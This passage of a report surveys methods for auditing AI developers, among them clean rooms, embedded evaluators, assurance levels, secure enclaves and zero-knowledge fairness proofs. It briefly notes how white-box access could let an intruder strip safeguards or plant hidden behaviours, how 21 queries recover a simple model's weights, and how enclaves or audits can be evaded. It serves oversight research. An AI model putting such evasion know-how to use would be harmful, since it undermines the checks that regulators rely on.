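In a supervised on-site review, the auditor reads the original files but the company keeps them. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from company mergers. A firm that may buy a rival needs to see the rival's contracts, but must not exploit them if the deal fails. The two firms set up a "clean room", an isolated office or computer system, and a "clean team", whose members read the secrets but take no part in decisions the secrets could influence. An AI auditor could work the same way, on a monitored computer the developer supplies.

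*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) adds escorts, permissions that depend on each reviewer's role, and a log of the files each reviewer opens. Lawyers may have to approve documents and monitor access, and reviewers usually charge for their time, so longer reviews cost more. The Huawei centre and OpenAI's six days with its investigators were versions of this design, so it has been tried more than the others. Auditors will still remember what they read, and they have to trust that the company has brought every relevant file into the room.

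Homewood and colleagues also cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count is not limited to auditors, and it can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many third parties had access without causing an incident.

A log of the auditor's work protects the company's secrets but exposes the auditor's tests. Like Bucknall and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to work privately, in test environments that the company cannot watch or influence. As a compromise, a regulator could hold the log and open it only after a suspected leak.

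### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months or years but answers to an outside organisation. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a review into four tiers, which help to explain what the longer stay is for:

- structural: organisation charts, board minutes and public statements;
- procedural: manuals, internal reports and approval emails;
- operational: staff interviews, meetings, casual conversations and walk-throughs of a process;
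- technical: system logs, test results and the model itself.

A visiting auditor can collect most of the documents in a week, but much of the operational evidence is available only to an auditor who is present during the work. An auditor who sat in on the bank's release meetings might hear a manager waive a test that the file later lists as complete.

The public still sees only what the evaluator is allowed to publish, and has to trust that the evaluator remains independent after a year of working beside the staff. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want somebody other than the company to pay for engagements this deep, which they expect to cost several million dollars a year. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff might move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace, and recommend private interviews and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow people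 to say. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors are a step towards embedding evaluators, but they are only weeks old.

### Checking the company's own audit

An outsider can also examine the in-house team's work instead of starting again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the view of an association of leading AI developers, uses the word "confirmation" for this and describes three versions:

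- **Replication.** The outsider reruns selected tests, especially those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold.
- **Methodology review.** The outsider asks whether a test measures what it should. Questions about pathogens, for example, may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon.
- **Holistic review.** The outsider follows the reasoning from the test results to the decision to release the model.

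The two kinds of review require documents but not the model's weights, so the company reveals little. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were largely of this kind. The outsider has to trust that the documents describe what happened, and the Forum accepts that a methodology review will miss mistakes in how a test was carried out. Replication can catch such mistakes, but it requires a nearly identical model and the exact original instructions. The randomness in a language model's answers also makes the results harder to compare.

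Rerunning a sample of the internal team's tests probably takes less of an outside reviewer's time than the other options. A reviewer at the bank could pick 500 of the team's test applications at random, rerun them, and gain some confidence in the rest if the results match. But the reviewer would also miss whatever the internal team failed to test. For example, if nobody at the bank ever compared the two districts, the reviewer would have no comparison to replicate.

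### Dividing the audit among several firms

A company can give the weights to one auditor, the training data to a second and the governance records to a third, so that no outsider can reconstruct the whole system. Brundage and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and say that other sectors with secrets to protect already use it.

Homewood and colleagues recommend combining firms because no single kind of firm has all the necessary skills. They rate the four largest accounting firms high on reviewing compliance and handling secrets but low on knowledge of frontier AI. They rate organisations such as METR high on AI but low on compliance reviews, which they had never done. The company could hire the firms separately, hire a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts the rest. Separate contracts cost more to set up and may leave it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

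The drawback is that auditors working in separate compartments can miss a fault that shows only when their findings are combined. Suppose one auditor finds that the loan model penalises applicants who work for a certain employer, and another finds in the training records that half the district works there. Neither finding is alarming alone. A lead auditor who sees both would notice the problem, but each time findings are shared this way, it weakens the separation meant to protect the secrets.

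### A full report for a few and a summary for everyone

Auditors can write one complete report for people with a duty of confidence and a shorter one for the public. Software companies already advertise their security certificates while showing the underlying reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues describe three degrees of openness for AI developers:

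| Approach | The public learns | Selected customers, industry bodies and officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | That a review took place | Nothing more |
| More ambitious | The overall result | A summary |
| Comprehensive | A summary | Detailed results |

An announcement that a review took place gives the public almost no information, since the company could make the same announcement after failing. A public summary is more useful, but readers must trust that it reflects the full report. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write the summary, as often happens in finance. Writing two versions takes little extra work. This arrangement works best when someone who receives the confidential full report can act on it, as the European Commission can with the audits of large platforms.

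A developer that chose the minimalist option throughout would hire an accounting firm, show it only structural evidence, and continue releasing models regardless of the firm's findings. Homewood and colleagues present this as a possible starting point. Such an audit might reveal a missing policy, but it could hardly establish that anyone follows the existing policies.

### How much confidence each level can support

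Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) link an auditor's access to the confidence others can place in the audit's conclusion. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Added access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
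| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high: years | Weights, training data and safety-related messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
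| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The January 2026 paper on the AAL scale recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leaders. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Real engagements do not always fit the scale. The investigators at OpenAI had internal records and interviews typical of AAL-2, but they had less time than an AAL-1 audit allows and could not query the main model. No one has measured how often an audit at each level misses a fault, so the levels describe what an auditor ought to be able to find.

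The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and weights. In its view, outsiders complement in-house work but do not replace it, and developers engage them at the times and depths they expect to be most useful. Brundage and colleagues also adjust access to the audit's purpose, so the main disagreement is over who decides what is necessary. The Forum's approach is sensible when a developer wants a biologist to check a biology test, but it works badly when the auditor is checking whether the developer is hiding something, because the developer would be choosing what the auditor sees.

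### Matching precautions to the risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to replace general fears about access with a list of specific dangers. They work at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI held workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI developers for the project, which Google supported.

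The framework uses three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The access levels describe what the evaluator can see, while the AALs describe how far others can rely on the result. A matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as model theft or accidental exposure. Permission to change a model's internals carries the highest overall risk, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour. Reading the weights makes theft easier but does not allow tampering. Ordinary queries are among the lowest overall risks, though someone who sends enough of them can train an imitation of the model.

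Stolen passwords and accounts left open after the audit make every kind of access more dangerous. The thief who took METR's key in March exploited this sort of weakness. A second login step, credentials that expire automatically, and a checklist for closing accounts are cheap remedies. To protect the weights themselves, Hurel and colleagues list environments that prevent copying, security screening of staff, and contracts that require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards.

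In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta was distributing the model for research, not for an audit, but the leak shows that approving recipients gives little protection if they can take a copy away.

The ratings are based on published incidents and expert opinion, and some of the dangers are still hypothetical. Some of the precautions would also hinder an auditor. If a developer limits queries and reviews their pattern, as the framework suggests, it might block the 9,600 applications needed to compare two districts, and it would learn what the auditor was testing.

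### Interfaces that return only results

With a restricted interface, the auditor can have an analysis run on the model without receiving a copy of it. In a typical design, the company supplies a description of its files and a dummy model for practice. The auditor writes and submits a program. The company checks that the program does not simply copy out the weights, runs it on the real model and sends back the result. At the bank, the program could count how many past decisions would change if the weight on the address were zero.

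Results can leak secrets too. The simple loan model can be rewritten as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If the interface returns the exact probability p for any invented applicant, each query gives the auditor one linear equation. A model that uses 20 facts about each applicant has 21 unknowns (20 weights and the constant b), so 21 well-chosen queries reveal them all. To slow down copying, the bank could return only approvals and refusals, round the probabilities, or release only averages over many applicants, but these limits also make some audits less precise.

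The auditor has to trust the company to run the program on the right model and report the true result. OpenMined has built PySyft, a software framework for remote analysis. According to Brundage and colleagues, trials of PySyft with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips to protect both sides. The trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

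### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit design that uses an enclave to let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

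Before sending anything secret, both sides need to verify which program the enclave is running. They do this by remote attestation, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can produce two different files with the same hash.

1. The enclave starts a program that both sides have been able to inspect. It creates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a private key for decrypting it, which never leaves the enclave.
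2. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash and the public key together, using a secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the hardware maker's published key, and compare the hash with that of the program they inspected. If both match, they know that the public key belongs to an enclave running that program.
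4. The developer encrypts the model with the public key, and the auditor does the same with the test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave runs the test in a closed compartment and releases a single overall result.
6. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

A customer can later use the model through another enclave, which loads it only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. The customer then knows that the audited model produced the answer, which ordinary access to the model doesn't guarantee.

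The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to fit the enclave's memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. The enclave could not use a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs such models.

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on a graphics processor, no enclave |
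|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.84 tokens a second | 202 tokens a second |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor. The enclave itself about doubled the processing time, and the slower type of chip accounted for the rest of the difference. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on graphics processors could reduce the total overhead to about five times. When they wrote, such enclaves could not span several processors, which is necessary to run the largest models.

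Compressing the model creates a further problem, because the auditor then tests a copy instead of the model on sale. The enclave can do the compression and certify that the copy came from the original, but the copy could still treat a district differently than the original does.

Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was also the cloud provider. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave, for example by watching a chip's activity from outside. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would make a result harder to fake but would weaken secrecy, since a single broken enclave could leak the weights. A dishonest auditor might also try to smuggle out weights in the test result. The design therefore releases only one overall result, and a regulator agrees to the test in advance.

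### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. **Commitment.** The company publishes a hash of the weights, mixed with a random number so that nobody can confirm a guess. It cannot change the weights afterwards without the hash giving it away.
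2. **Test.** The company and the auditor write the test as a public calculation.
3. **Proof.** The company runs the calculation in private. It produces a file proving that the calculation used the committed weights and gave the stated result.
4. **Check.** Anyone can verify the file without the weights and without the company's help.

The proof works because a computer can turn a calculation into a long list of equations that only a correct run satisfies. The checker tests all the equations together without seeing the numbers in them, and has a negligible chance of accepting a false result. Producing the proof takes far more computing than checking it.

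Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that also proves how a model came about. The developer commits to its training data and proves, one batch at a time, that training on those data produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request a calculation on the data, the weights or both. For an image classifier, proving a training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits from cloud prices:

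| Question | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Does a film recommender rank an item lower than it should? (accurate to 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
| The same, accurate to 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| How do the groups in a set of training images compare? | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the training changed? | $8,456 |

The third audit used about a thousand photographs of flowers, so the figure shows what such a calculation costs but not how well it detects discrimination. ZkAudit hides the weights and data but reveals the model's architecture, which a frontier developer might also want to keep secret.

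Proving how a large language model was trained would take far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* therefore proves only how the finished model performs on a test. The auditor chooses the test texts after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer then sees the texts, so an audit of a new version needs fresh ones.

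For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the commitment took two to three and a half minutes. The proof for a text of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. With 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds. These figures are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete audit would take longer. If each of the 9,600 cases in a comparison of two groups needed its own proof, one graphics processor would take four and a half to six and a half days with one of the smaller models, though a developer could divide the work among many processors. Liang and colleagues did not test models as large as the leading commercial ones, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

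### Proving that a loan model is fair

Suppose a regulator requires that the bank's approval rates inside and outside the district differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The bank wants to prove that its model complies without revealing the weights or any borrower's file.

The bank first commits to three things: the weights, the cut-off for refusing a loan, and a dataset of 5,000 applications from the district and 5,000 from elsewhere. The public calculation then works out z for each application from the facts and the weights. The bank approves an application if the estimated probability of default, p, is at most the cut-off c. Since p rises whenever z rises, this is the same as checking that

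z ≤ ln(c / (1 − c))

The proof can therefore avoid the exponential function, which is awkward to express in equations, and use only multiplication, addition and comparison.

Let A be the number of approvals in the district and B the number elsewhere. With 5,000 applications in each group, a gap of 5 points equals 250 approvals, so the bank has to prove that

|A − B| ≤ 250

Suppose A is 3,700 and B is 3,900. The approval rates are then 74% and 78%, the difference is 200 approvals, and the model passes. The bank publishes one commitment for the model and its cut-off, another for the dataset, the word "pass" and the proof. An outsider who checks the proof can confirm that the committed model met the limit on the committed data without learning the approval rates, the weights or who applied.

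None of these prototypes tested a loan model, but proving one with 20 weights should take far less computation than proving an image classifier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a related system, Confidential-PROFITT. It proves that the training of a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions) obeyed fairness constraints, without revealing the tree or the data.

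### What remains open after the proof

The bank chose the dataset, so it could have left out the weakest applications from the district before making the commitment, and the proof would still be valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. A regulator could make the bank commit to its complete register of applications and then use public random numbers to draw the sample. Refused applicants could check that the register contains their own records, which would make omissions risky for the bank.

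Even with an honest random sample, the gap among all applicants could exceed the 5-point limit, because the measured gap of 4 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 5.7 points. The proof is practically certain for these 10,000 applications but does not account for the margin of error. A cautious regulator could require the whole interval to lie below 5 points, and the bank could prove that instead.

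The measure may also be the wrong one. Suppose that 4,000 people in each group would repay a loan, and that the model approves these numbers:

| | District | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 3,100 | 3,700 |
| Approved, would default | 600 | 200 |
| Refused, would repay | 900 | 300 |
| Refused, would default | 400 | 800 |

The approval rates are still 74% and 78%, but the model refuses 22.5% of the reliable borrowers in the district and only 7.5% elsewhere. A fixed calculation that checks only approval rates would return "pass". Comparing refusal rates among reliable borrowers would be a better test, but the bank could not easily prove the result because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor who could explore the records might notice that approved borrowers from the district default about three times as often as those from elsewhere,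 and ask why.

Finally, the bank could commit to a fair model and use another one for real decisions. To rule this out, it would have to attach a proof to each decision, showing that the committed model produced it from the applicant's own details. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists individual model outputs, training and data preparation among the computations that researchers have proved in this way. Data preparation matters because a proof that starts after that step would miss a rule such as treating a missing income as zero. An auditor could instead draw refusal letters at random and ask for a proof of each, which would take less computation than proving every decision. Whenever the bank retrains the model, it needs a new commitment and a new fairness proof.
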